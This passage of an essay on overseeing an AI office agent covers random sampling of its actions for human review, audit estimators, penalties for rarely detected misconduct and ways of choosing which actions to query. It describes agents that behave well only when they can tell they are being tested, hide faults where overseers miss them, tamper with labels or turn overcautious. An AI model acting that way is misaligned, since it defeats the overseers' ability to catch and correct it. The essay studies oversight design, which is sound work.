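### Why the choice has to be random

Developers usually collect and label data, train a model on it and then deploy it. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two ways this can go wrong. The work can change until the old labels no longer fit it, or the training data can contain a coincidence that doesn't hold later. For example, if every email to a supplier in the training data was harmless, the model may learn that emails to suppliers are fine and approve one that contains another client's prices.

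Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling a random subset of the agent's real decisions and training on the labels. The agent makes each decision before a random draw determines whether it becomes training data, so queried and unqueried actions come from the same distribution. A model that does well on a large enough sample of queried actions must therefore also do well on the rest. The Atari blocker in *Trial without Error* lacked this protection because its human labels stopped after four hours, while the agent went on learning. With continued random labelling, the gaps in the blocker that the agent used most often would have been the most likely to appear in the sample.

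This depends on the agent not knowing which actions the overseer will see. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models someone who tests an AI agent before deploying it. If a misaligned agent can tell the test from real use, it behaves well in the test and pursues its own goals once deployed. The office agent would have a similar clue if the emails chosen for the overseer sat in the outbox for an extra minute. Christiano suspects that nobody will need a cryptographic random number generator to stop the agent from predicting which actions will be sampled, but he likes having an easy solution that would hold up in extreme cases.

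A convenience sample can mislead even when no agent is trying to game it. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a human checked an AI judge's verdicts by auditing the first rows of each file. In one file, five of the seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, which would very rarely happen in a random order (p = 0.005). The agreement rate on those rows is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the file. Likewise, an overseer who judged the office agent's first 100 actions each morning would see plenty of calendar tidying and miss Friday afternoon's payments run.

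### Estimating how often the model is wrong

Suppose the agent takes N actions. Let dᵢ be 1 if the overseer would disagree with the model's verdict on action i, and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the probability of a query about that action, and let qᵢ be 1 if the query happens. The estimated rate of disagreement is

D̂ = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ / pᵢ) dᵢ

An action with a 1% chance of a query counts 100 times when the overseer does see it, because it stands for about 100 actions like it. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) includes the short proof that such an estimate is unbiased. On average qᵢ equals pᵢ, so qᵢ/pᵢ averages 1, and D̂ averages out to the true rate however bad the model is. If the coin flips are independent, the variance is

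Var(D̂) = (1/N²) Σ dᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ

The gate in the earlier example misses 10 of the day's 100 bad actions and wrongly blocks 198 good ones, so it disagrees with the overseer on 208 actions, or 2.08%. With a 1% query rate, an estimate of this disagreement rate from one day has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. Over 30 days the standard deviation falls to 0.26 points, which is small enough to tell a 2% disagreement rate from a 3% one.

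Repeating the estimate every month measures drift, whether the change is in the model, the agent's work or the overseer's standards. In an ordinary month the overseer answers 3,000 queries and disagrees with the gate on about 62, give or take 8. Two months would have to differ by about 22 disagreements before the developer could be reasonably sure that something had changed. Missed disapprovals are much harder to track, because the sample should contain only three a month and chance alone will produce six or more in about one month in twelve.

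#### Asking about some actions more than others

The weights matter most when the query rate varies. Suppose 500 of the day's actions are payments, and 50 of the 208 disagreements are about them. The developer asks about 10% of payments and 0.5% of everything else, which still comes to roughly 100 queries. The overseer disagrees in about 6% of the raw answers, nearly three times the true rate, because payments are over-represented. Counting each disagreement about a payment 10 times and every other disagreement 200 times gives an estimate of total disagreements that averages 208. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) uses weights of this kind to correct the bias from letting a learner pick its own examples, for instance by asking where it is most uncertain.

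But the correction can be noisy. In this example the standard deviation of a day's estimate rises from 1.4 points to 1.8, because most disagreements are on actions that the overseer now rarely sees. The developer learns more about payments but gets a less precise estimate for the agent as a whole. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the variance can become very large where the query probability is small and the model's error is large, and proposes a compromise between targeted and uniform sampling that should do no worse than either. A simple version of this safeguard is to keep a minimum query rate for every kind of action.

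It may also be better to leave the weights out of training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that such weights usually improve the estimate of a model's error but can be useless or even harmful for training neural networks. So a developer might use the weights only in the audit.

#### Letting the model's predictions do some of the work

A developer may also want to know how many actions the overseer would reject in total, and here the approval model's own predictions can help. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) starts from an identity that holds for any predictor:

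true average = average prediction + average of (true answer − prediction)

The model scores every action, so its average prediction can be computed without asking the overseer. The overseer's sampled answers are needed only to estimate the correction, which is the average difference between the overseer's answers and the model's predictions. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) does this with unequal query rates, weighting each sampled difference by 1/p, where p is the probability of querying that action. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is very inaccurate, and its variance depends on the size of the differences.

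A developer can easily make the estimate worse by using a gate's block-or-allow verdicts as predictions. With a constant query rate, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared gaps between the predictions and the overseer's answers. If the developer ignores the model and uses only the overseer's answers, that sum is 100, one for each bad action. Using the verdicts as predictions raises it to 208. But blocked actions deserve rejection about 31% of the time and allowed ones about 0.1%. Using those calibrated probabilities as predictions lowers the sum to about 72, which gives the developer a better estimate from the same queries.

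#### How good the audit is

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the overseer's answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) simulates human checkers who see an AI's answer, catch some of its errors and otherwise accept its answer. The usual corrected estimate is then biased. If the office overseer caught only half of the gate's errors, the audit would show a disagreement rate of about 1% when the true rate was 2%. The obvious precaution is to hide the model's verdict until the overseer has given theirs.

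Researchers already audit AI judges in roughly this way. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), people checked a random 20% of an automated judge's results and agreed with 261 out of 272. All 11 disagreements were about degree, and the judge had mostly been too strict. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used random samples of 30 papers at each step of an automated literature review. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full-text review, where the disagreements arose because it couldn't open the papers. An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, and so miss errors that a person would notice.

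Both audits are big enough to reveal a common problem but far too small to reveal a rare one. If a sample of 30 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, and with a sample of 272 it could still be 1%.

### Errors too rare to show up

The gate in the example misses ten bad actions a day, or 0.1% of everything the agent does. The chance that n random queries contain none of them is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n has to satisfy

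1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n ≈ 3,000. At 100 queries a day this takes 30 days, and during those 30 days about 300 such errors occur. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, it would take 82 years.

With a 1% query rate, each error has a 1% chance of being seen by the overseer, so it takes 100 errors on average to catch one, and about 300 to be 95% sure of catching one. These numbers are the same whether the error happens ten times a day or twice a year, though the rarer error takes longer to find. A hundred badly worded emails are a nuisance, but if the error is leaking a contract, the firm may go out of business before the overseer sees a case.

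Sampling an error once doesn't fix it either. The model has to infer from one rejection what the overseer objected to, and it may need several more to learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

### Why a predictable mistake should come to an end

Christiano argues that a capable learner under counterfactual oversight is unlikely to "predictably behave badly". Suppose the approval model keeps accepting emails that quote one client's prices to another, and anyone looking at the overseer's answers so far could predict that it would do so again. A model that differs only in rejecting those emails would then fit the answers better, and a good learner ought to find that model or one like it. Because the coin picks the queried emails at random, the learner can't do well on them while still failing on the others.

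*Online guarantees and AI control* sets out the assumption behind this approach. Under a batch guarantee, a trained predictor will do well on new cases from the same distribution as its training data, which is hard to rely on because real work changes. Under an online guarantee, a predictor that keeps learning will perform nearly as well in total, over any sequence of cases, as the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. The gap between their total performances is called the regret.

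A toy learner shows why the regret can be small. It has a million candidate models, one of which always agrees with the overseer, and it decides each case by majority vote. Whenever the overseer catches a mistake, the developer throws out every candidate that voted for it, which is at least half of them. After at most 20 such mistakes, only the right model is left. Doubling the number of candidates raises that maximum by one.

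However, the bound of 20 covers only the mistakes that the overseer sees. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a learner that gets feedback on 1% of its decisions. Each mistake the overseer sees then means 100 bad decisions, 99 of them uncorrected, so ten mistakes mean 1,000 bad decisions. For the toy learner, the total is about 2,000. Christiano calls this the biggest reason for having a substantial chance of oversight, and it also led him to look for something better than purely random queries.

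The guarantee also requires the developer to keep training the model, because a frozen model can repeat the same error forever. The comparison class must include a model that gets the case right. Nobody has proved such a bound for large neural networks, since the standard proof needs a bowl-shaped loss function. Christiano expects networks to behave much as if the bound held, which is reasonable but unproven.

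Christiano also points out that a predictor could outperform its comparison class on thousands of trivial details, give completely wrong answers in the few cases that matter, and still match the class overall. An office model, for example, could predict approval of calendar entries very well and approval of bank transfers very badly. He considers this an unnatural way for a predictor to behave, and would rule it out by comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as one that defers to ordinary human judgment on important decisions. He finds this fix unsatisfying. In the office case, the developer would do better to audit transfers separately.

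### One mistake that can't be undone

The argument does not protect the firm from a single disastrous action. If the agent wires the firm's savings to a fraudster, there is a 99% chance that the coin lands tails and the overseer never gets a query. If it lands heads, the overseer may not read about the transfer until that evening. A regret bound counts the loss as one mistake, so the learner can still easily meet the bound.

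Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with guarantees of this kind assume that every mistake is recoverable. Christiano makes the assumption explicit in *Low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the AI's total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, to be no more than about

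ρ × k × √T

If the agent runs for four times as long, the allowed loss doubles, so the average loss per decision halves. This is reassuring as long as ρk, the damage the agent can do before retraining, is small compared with what is at stake overall, as it is for calendar entries. But if a transfer could bankrupt the firm, ρ is the value of the firm, and the bound allows a loss greater than that.

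Christiano had separated the two problems earlier, in *Active learning for opaque predictors*. A predictor may keep making errors in situations that queries rarely cover, or a few errors may be catastrophic. He thought the first problem was more important and fundamental. That seems right for a scheme that relies on learning from feedback, but a single bad transfer could still ruin a firm.

In practice, the agent should query the overseer with probability 1 before any action that can't be undone, and wait for the reply. This works only if somebody can recognise those actions in advance. It also gives up the speed gained by predicting approval, so it suits bank transfers better than a self-driving car. For cases where the agent has no time to ask, Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* proposes having the overseer judge invented situations before the agent meets real ones. The Alignment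 Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of estimating how likely a model is to behave catastrophically on a given range of inputs.

### Judgments that arrive late

Christiano allows the human's answer to come long after the action. The direct effect is more repeated errors before the model can learn from the answer. An error that happens ten times a day happens about 100 times before a 1% sample catches it, and another 70 times if the overseer takes a week to answer. The delay affects Christiano's formula through k. An agent that waits until evening for its feedback makes up to 10,000 decisions first.

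A late answer may also depend on the effects of the agent's action. For example, the overseer may rate the email more highly by the evening because the supplier has written back to say thank you. *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two versions of the agent's task. In the first, the agent predicts how the overseer will score each possible action and takes those scores as given. In the second, the agent also predicts how each action would change the scores. Christiano thinks the first version is more useful for controlling AI, and it is usually easier to achieve. If the agent's actions affect late answers, training on those answers pushes the agent towards the second version.

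*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) adds a condition that prevents this. The AI's output must not influence the person who supplies the label, so it has to stay hidden from that person until a program compares it with the label. An approval model can meet this condition while it is only being tested, but this is harder once the model decides whether an email goes out, because the email's effects can then influence the overseer. The developer can get close by showing the saved proposal to an overseer who hasn't heard what happened next, though a small firm may not have such a person.

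Alex Turner objected that even a sealed system gets its labels from the physical world, so a system trying to score well might look for ways to change them. Christiano replied that standard training doesn't reward such tampering, and that the worry is whether training could produce a model that tries it anyway. Dai came to think this was harder to rule out than he had supposed. For an approval model that screens office emails, hindsight is a much more likely source of bad labels than tampering.

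### Improbable oversight

Besides training and testing the approval model, the overseer's verdicts on the sample can deter the agent from forbidden actions if the developer also uses them to train the policy. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making the penalty for a forbidden action inversely proportional to the chance of detecting it. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments should be harsher when they are less certain.

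Saunders was responding to a problem Christiano describes in *Informed oversight*, where an overseer can struggle to reward an agent properly even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose an agent has to write an original essay using a large library. The overseer can compare the essay with only a few of the books, so it will usually miss plagiarism. But if it picks the books at random, it always has some chance of picking the one the agent copied.

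Let g be the agent's gain from a forbidden action, p the chance of detection and c the penalty. If the agent forfeits the gain when the overseer catches it, the expected reward is

(1 − p)g − pc

which is negative when c is greater than g(1 − p)/p. For a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be above 99. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, it has to be above 100. And p is the chance of detection, which is lower than the query rate if the overseer sometimes misses what is wrong. An overseer who sees 1% of actions and notices half of the bad ones needs a penalty above 199.

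#### The effect on training

Saunders assumes that the agent understands how the rewards work. An agent that knows the penalty and the odds can do the sum and avoid the forbidden action without ever trying it. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover the penalty, and the rewards it sees are extremely noisy. Their variance is

p(1 − p)(g + c)²

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 100, the forbidden action has an average reward of −0.01 and a standard deviation of about 10. A learner would need roughly 4 million trials to be confident that the average is below zero. Raising the penalty to 200 doubles the standard deviation but lowers the average to −1.01, which cuts the number of trials to about 1,600. A penalty barely above the threshold is therefore a poor choice for a learner.

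In the short run, the agent mostly learns the wrong lesson. If a round of training contains 100 forbidden actions, there is a 37% chance that the overseer catches none of them, and the algorithm then makes the forbidden action more common. When the overseer does catch one, the penalty can outweigh everything else the agent learned in that round. Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, but a limit of −10 would give the forbidden action an average reward of +0.89, which would defeat the scheme. Large penalties also weaken the theoretical guarantees. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* notes that regret in standard models often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst payoffs.

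An approval model can reduce the noise. Suppose the policy's reward for each action is the model's predicted rating Â, plus a correction of (h − Â)/p whenever the overseer is asked and gives a rating h. On average the reward equals the overseer's rating, for the same reason that the audit estimate is unbiased. If the overseer would rate a forbidden action at −1 and the model predicts −0.9, the reward's standard deviation at a 1% query rate is about 1, compared with about 10 without the model. The improvement depends on the model already predicting a low rating for the forbidden action, so it is smallest for new kinds of misbehaviour.

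#### What else the penalty encourages

Huge penalties can also make an agent too cautious when it means to behave but isn't sure what counts as forbidden. In Saunders's example, an agent can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, the agent might match somebody's book by accident, so it picks the blog post even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare. An office agent might likewise avoid the firm's biggest and most complicated client.

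Worse, the agent has an incentive to choose actions whose faults are hard to spot. Random sampling limits this a little, because the agent can't affect the chance that the overseer is asked about an action. But it can still make the overseer less likely to notice a problem, for example by burying a doubtful payment in a long, tedious report.

Saunders would rather have the agent minimise the probability that its action is forbidden at all. His revised penalty does this if the overseer knows the chance of detection for each action, which he admits is unrealistic. A deliberately low estimate of that chance still deters actions that the agent knows are forbidden, but leaves the agent somewhat overcautious. With random queries, the developer knows exactly how likely an action is to be sampled, but has to estimate how likely the overseer is to catch a bad action once it is sampled. The developer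 can do this by planting known bad actions among the queries and counting how many the overseer catches.

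## Choosing which actions to ask about

With random sampling, the overseer spends most of their time on actions they were always going to approve. The office overseer rejects about one of the 100 randomly chosen actions they judge each day. If the developer instead drew all 100 from the 288 actions that the gate blocks, the overseer would reject about 31. Researchers call this kind of targeting active learning. A program scores each unjudged action by how useful the overseer's answer would be, then shows the overseer the highest-scoring ones.

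### Four rules and four actions

Most selection rules use the approval model's predictions. Suppose the developer has trained three approval models on the same judgments, starting each from different random weights. Let pᵢ be model i's estimate of the chance that the overseer approves an action, and let p̄ be the average of the three estimates.

**Predictive uncertainty** is the entropy of the average prediction:

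H(p̄) = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)

This peaks at 0.69 when p̄ is 0.5 and falls to zero as p̄ approaches 0 or 1.

**Ensemble disagreement** is the spread of the three predictions, for example their standard deviation.

**Expected information gain** measures how much the answer should reveal about which of the three models is right:

H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which model to trust.

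**Expected effect on the agent's choice** is the loss the agent expects if it acts now, minus the loss it expects if it hears the answer first. For a gate that can only allow or block, and an overseer whose answer settles the matter, this is

min((1 − p̄)M, p̄B)

where M is again the harm from a missed disapproval and B the harm from a false block.

The table shows four actions the office agent might propose. For the first three, M is $20 and B is $5. The fourth is an invoice payment, where paying a bad invoice would lose $20,000 and holding up a good one would cost $100 in late fees.

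| Proposed action | Three predictions | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Information gain | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a client a joke | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | **0.69** | 0 | 0 | $2.50 |
| Share the holiday calendar with a contractor | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.67 | **0.24** | 0.14 | $3.00 |
| Copy a new client into a project email | 0.50, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.23 | **0.19** | $3.47 |
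| Pay a $20,000 invoice | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.001 | **$97** |

Each rule picks a different action. Approval of the joke is the most uncertain, but all three models predict that the overseer approves of half such jokes, so we would learn very little from one more answer. The predictions about the calendar are the most spread out. The project email still has a higher information gain than the calendar, because two of the models predict approval with near certainty. A "no" would almost rule them out and raise the probability that the third model is right from 33% to 96%.

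The three models barely differ on the invoice, and all of them predict approval. The gate still blocks it, because a 3% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $600, while a 97% chance of a needless $100 fee is an expected loss of $97. An answer from the overseer would save that $97 in expectation. The other rules don't factor in the stakes, so they rank the invoice below a joke or barely above it.

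*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists further rules. Some estimate how much an answer would change the model or reduce its errors. Others, called "density-aware", favour cases that resemble many others.

### Asking when the answer would change the decision

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a simulated car that asks its passenger to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and overtaking. The car keeps a probability for each of many possible sets of driving preferences. The value of a question is

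Σ P(answer) · max E[Q(a) | answer] − max E[Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the total reward that would follow from action a, and each maximum is over the available actions. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum inside the average, which would make every question worth zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.) If every possible answer would leave the car doing the same thing, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the car is. The car asks only when the best available question is worth more than a threshold.

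Twenty-two people tried this rule and two alternatives, without knowing which was which. One alternative had the car ask when it was most uncertain, and the other had it ask at random moments. With the value rule, the car asked 8.2 questions on average and missed the person's preferred speed by 7.9%. With random timing, it asked 8.8 and missed by 11.3%. The uncertainty rule led to more questions (10.3) and a larger error (14.7%) than random timing. It also made the car ask the same question at consecutive steps 8.5 times on average, which never happened with the value rule.

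This is good evidence for choosing questions by how much the answers could affect the agent's decisions, rather than by how uncertain the agent is, but the car had advantages that an office agent lacks. The researchers had trained it in advance on a range of driving preferences, so it already had a rough model of the kinds of passenger it might carry. The method also assumes that the person answers immediately.

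### Looking for convincing mistakes

A developer with an independent sign that an action was wrong can use it to find the approval model's errors. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did this at OpenAI with mathematics problems. A language model wrote solutions one line at a time, and people marked each line as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks. Marking lines is close to judging an agent's actions, since a person can assess each small step separately.

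To choose which solutions to show people, the researchers looked for ones that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, which a program could check. In nearly every such solution, the reward model had to be wrong about at least one line, and a person could find out which. The researchers retrained the model on the latest labels several times during collection and ended up with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. When the finished model picked the best of many attempts at each test problem, 78.2% of its picks were correct.

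Human labels were too expensive for a controlled test of the selection rule, so Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on labels from the large reward model instead. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones, and 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, whether right or wrong. This scheme was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

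That figure comes from an experiment in which a model provided the labels, and the result may differ with people. The gain also seemed to shrink in the largest run, where the model labelled 200 of the 1,000 solutions for each problem. The researchers suspected that labelling such a large share left too little variety to choose from. They tried retraining the selector as labels came in, but the process was unstable and the results were no better.

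The developer of an office agent could copy this idea by searching for actions that the approval model confidently accepted but that later led to a complaint or a refund. The overseer should judge each saved proposal without being told about the complaint or refund.

### Whether targeting beats random choice

More recent results are mixed. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also labelled mathematics solutions by the step. They attached many small prediction heads to one shared language model, and asked for labels when the average prediction was less than 95% confident or the heads disagreed by more than a small amount. With half the labels, the model matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions and beat random selection by 3.3 percentage points. Combining uncertainty and disagreement worked better than using either alone.

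Results are less consistent for comparisons between whole replies. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, picked two of the answers for comparison, and trained a reward model on the results. The table shows how much each rule for picking the two answers improved the reward model's score on a standard benchmark. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

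| How the pair was chosen | Gain in benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 |
| One likely good answer, one likely bad (DRTS) | 0.312 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.278 |
| Two likely good answers (MaxMinLCB) | 0.230 |
| Two likely good answers (DTS) | 0.224 |

By the researchers' own standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing one at random. The two rules at the bottom were clearly worse. They come from research on finding the best option quickly, so they keep comparing strong answers with each other, and the model learns little about what makes an answer bad.

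Researchers don't agree on how far apart the two answers should be. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends pairs that differ moderately in reward and cover a wide variety of cases, and reports better results than other selection methods. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains, from a method that adapts to how hard the problem is.

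In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons instead of choosing them at random. They fitted language models directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model, and collected new comparisons as each model changed. Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted gap. It was no better than random choice overall, and it was worse with one of the stronger judges. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random choice. The rule did help one weak model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The experiments covered one selection rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

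One likely reason for the difference is the source of the candidates. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among several replies from the same model. An office agent's drafts also come from one policy, so choosing carefully which drafts to compare may help little. Careful choice can help more with yes-or-no queries, because 99 out of 100 random ones end in approval.

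None of these four experiments with reported numbers, from Lightman and colleagues onwards, used human answers to measure the benefit of selection. A person is likely to be least reliable on the close calls that an uncertainty rule picks. In the Atari and robotics work by Christiano and colleagues, choosing queries by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random.

### Asking about actions that never happened

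Every method described so far selects from actions the agent has already proposed or taken. ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), instead generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge. The person can then reject a catastrophe before any agent causes it.

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that a program can simulate what would follow from a series of actions.
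2. Search for a simulated sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J is a score for how useful a question about τ would be, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the environment model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be.
3. Ask the user to label every step of the sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Refit an ensemble of reward models to the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied.
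5. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using the learned rewards.

The program uses four versions of J in turn. The first favours sequences on which the ensemble disagrees, using a measure equal to the information gain in the office example. The second favours the highest predicted reward, to expose behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. The third favours the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that ordinary experience rarely supplies. The last selects sequences unlike any that the user has labelled.

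In the clearest experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal, so it rarely went near the trap. In the test it started on the trap's side. Methods that collected judgments only about places the agent had visited produced reward models that never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

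The researchers designed the task to produce this contrast, and the "user" was a program that always gave the right label. Asking about random positions across the map also worked, but more slowly. So most of the benefit in this task came from being able to ask about unvisited places, and the choice of J mattered less. The best level of realism for the questions also varied by task. Only unrealistic sequences could reach the trap, but in a car-racing game the realistic ones worked best.

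For the office agent, a developer could have a language model write proposals, such as forwarding one client's prices to another, and show them to the overseer without sending anything. This would supply rejections that a month of random queries might not. The overseer's answers can't be used to calibrate the model, because they don't show how often the agent makes such proposals.

#### Letting a person drive the simulator

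ReQueST's search is slow. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) found that it took over three minutes to compute each 50-step clip in the car-racing game. The best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting. The paper's own method, DROPJ, has a person produce the clips instead.

The researchers first trained a world model, a learned simulator, on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside the simulator for five minutes in total, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. A program cut this simulated driving into short clips and picked pairs at random. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe, and gave a preference only if both were. The researchers mention that other ways of picking pairs offered no significant advantage in early tests. The driver's choice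 of where to go had already determined which situations the clips showed.

The safety answers affect the labels used to train the reward model. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label of 0.75 fits best when the clips' scores differ by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, while with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The model therefore learns larger gaps for safety violations than for ordinary preferences, which it couldn't do from plain comparisons. The researchers chose the 0.75, so they decided how much more safety should count.

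With 500 answers, about an hour's work, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for bends and scored lower than a car trained on preferences that allowed ties. The safety questions added less than a second per answer. Having a person drive gave somewhat higher scores than ReQueST's search when both used the same kind of label, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and time on the grass didn't differ.

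These tests compared ten drives by the best model from each method, and the results depend mainly on one person's answers. Accuracy matters far more for answers about pairs with an unsafe clip than for answers about pairs of safe clips. DROPJ got only slightly worse when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but it failed when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

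### Questions a person can judge

A query is wasted if the overseer can't tell whether the action is a good one. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this for an assistant that suggests changes to a document or design. The chance that the user accepts a suggestion is

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

where ΔV is how much the change would improve things in the user's eyes, d is how far it departs from the current version, and g turns that distance into difficulty. A larger ρ means that difficulty puts the user off more, and a larger κ means that the user responds more decisively. A sweeping rewrite can be an improvement and still get a "no" because it would take too long to check.

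To learn ρ, the assistant has to suggest changes that are hard enough to test it. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the suggestion that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject. In its worked example (ΔV = d, g(d) = d², κ = 1, ρ = 0.5), the user is equally likely to accept or reject a suggestion at a distance of 2, but the most informative suggestion is at a distance of about 3, where the chance of acceptance is 17%.

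Zhu and colleagues turn this into a planner that considers each possible response and what to suggest after it. In simulations, the planner beat methods that ignored difficulty or looked only at the next response, as long as difficulty was the main obstacle. The paper therefore shows how to choose proposals that a simulated user can judge, if the developer can measure how hard each one is. It doesn't test the method on people, and its central assumption, that difficulty leads to rejection, may fail for them. Difficulty could instead lead to approval among users who approve prompts by reflex.

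An approval model will learn the wrong thing if it treats answers from overseers who couldn't evaluate an action as judgments of that action. An overseer who rejects a 40-page contract because they have no time to read it hasn't judged the contract to be bad. A "can't tell" button would keep such answers out of the training data, and the agent could then split the proposal into parts or add a summary of what has changed.

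### Errors that selection never finds

Most selection rules miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. Suppose all three office models give a 99.9% chance of approval to the supplier email that quotes another client's prices. Uncertainty, disagreement and information gain are then all close to zero. The rule used by Duan and colleagues would skip the email, because it discards whatever the ensemble is confident about. Training more models may not help, since they learn from the same data and may make the same error.

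Accounting for harm helps if someone has marked the action as dangerous. With M at $100,000, a 0.1% chance of disapproval amounts to $100 of expected harm, and the email goes to the top of the list. But a developer who had thought of this danger could have written a rule against it. Asking about convincing wrong solutions, as Lightman and colleagues do, or high-reward sequences, as ReQueST does, is better suited to this failure because both methods deliberately test confident predictions.

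The other failure concerns actions that the gate blocks. Learning theorists call it the apple tasting problem, after someone who can learn whether an apple is good only by biting into it. If they wrongly decide that green apples are sour, they stop eating them and never find out. Similarly, if the office overseer reviews only the actions that went ahead, the review misses the gate's 198 false blocks a day. It finds 10 errors in 9,712 actions, an error rate of 0.1%, while the gate's actual error rate across all actions is 2.08%.

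The model can also become stricter over time, because new rejections can make it block more actions, while the overseer never sees the blocked actions and so can't correct mistakes. For example, an overseer in a bad mood might reject a routine email to a new supplier. The model then starts blocking emails to that supplier, so the overseer never gets another one to approve.

Unlike the apple taster, an approval model can also learn from the cases it rejects. A bank can't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, but an overseer can still judge a blocked email, because approval doesn't depend on results. The developer only has to save blocked proposals and include them in the review.

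### Keeping some queries random

The remedy for both failures is to give every action some chance of being queried, whatever the model predicts. Suppose the office developer targets 80 of the day's 100 queries and draws the other 20 at random from all remaining actions, blocked or allowed. Each remaining action then has about a 0.2% chance of reaching the overseer.

The random queries reveal false blocks quickly. Even if the targeted queries never include a blocked action, the overseer will see one of the 198 false blocks every two or three days. Confident missed disapprovals take much longer to find. If there are ten a day, the overseer will see one about every 50 days, by which time about 500 will have occurred. If all 100 queries were random, the overseer would see one about every ten days, and if none were random, the overseer would never see one.

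One such discovery can be enough for the targeted queries to start finding similar cases. Once the overseer has rejected an email containing another client's prices, the retrained models may well disagree about other emails like it, and a disagreement rule will then select those emails.

The 20 random queries take ten minutes of the overseer's day and produce one rejection every five days. Twenty queries drawn from the blocked actions would produce about six rejections a day, so the developer gives up a lot of training data by choosing queries at random. But the random queries keep the audit unbiased, which it couldn't be if some actions had no chance of being queried.

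The developer can reduce this drawback by splitting the random draw. If 5 of the 20 daily queries go to blocked actions, the overseer finds three or four false blocks a day. With the other 15, it takes about 65 days, up from 50, to find an action that the model confidently predicted the overseer would approve but the overseer disapproves of.

Choosing which actions to ask about still won't catch errors that happen only once or twice a year. The overseer is much more likely to first encounter such an error in an invented example than in a real action.

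## How often to ask: the cost of queries against the cost of errors

So far the office overseer has judged 100 actions a day simply because that takes fifty minutes. Whether 100 is too many or too few depends on how valuable the overseer's time is and how much harm the agent's mistakes do.

### Go ahead, block or ask

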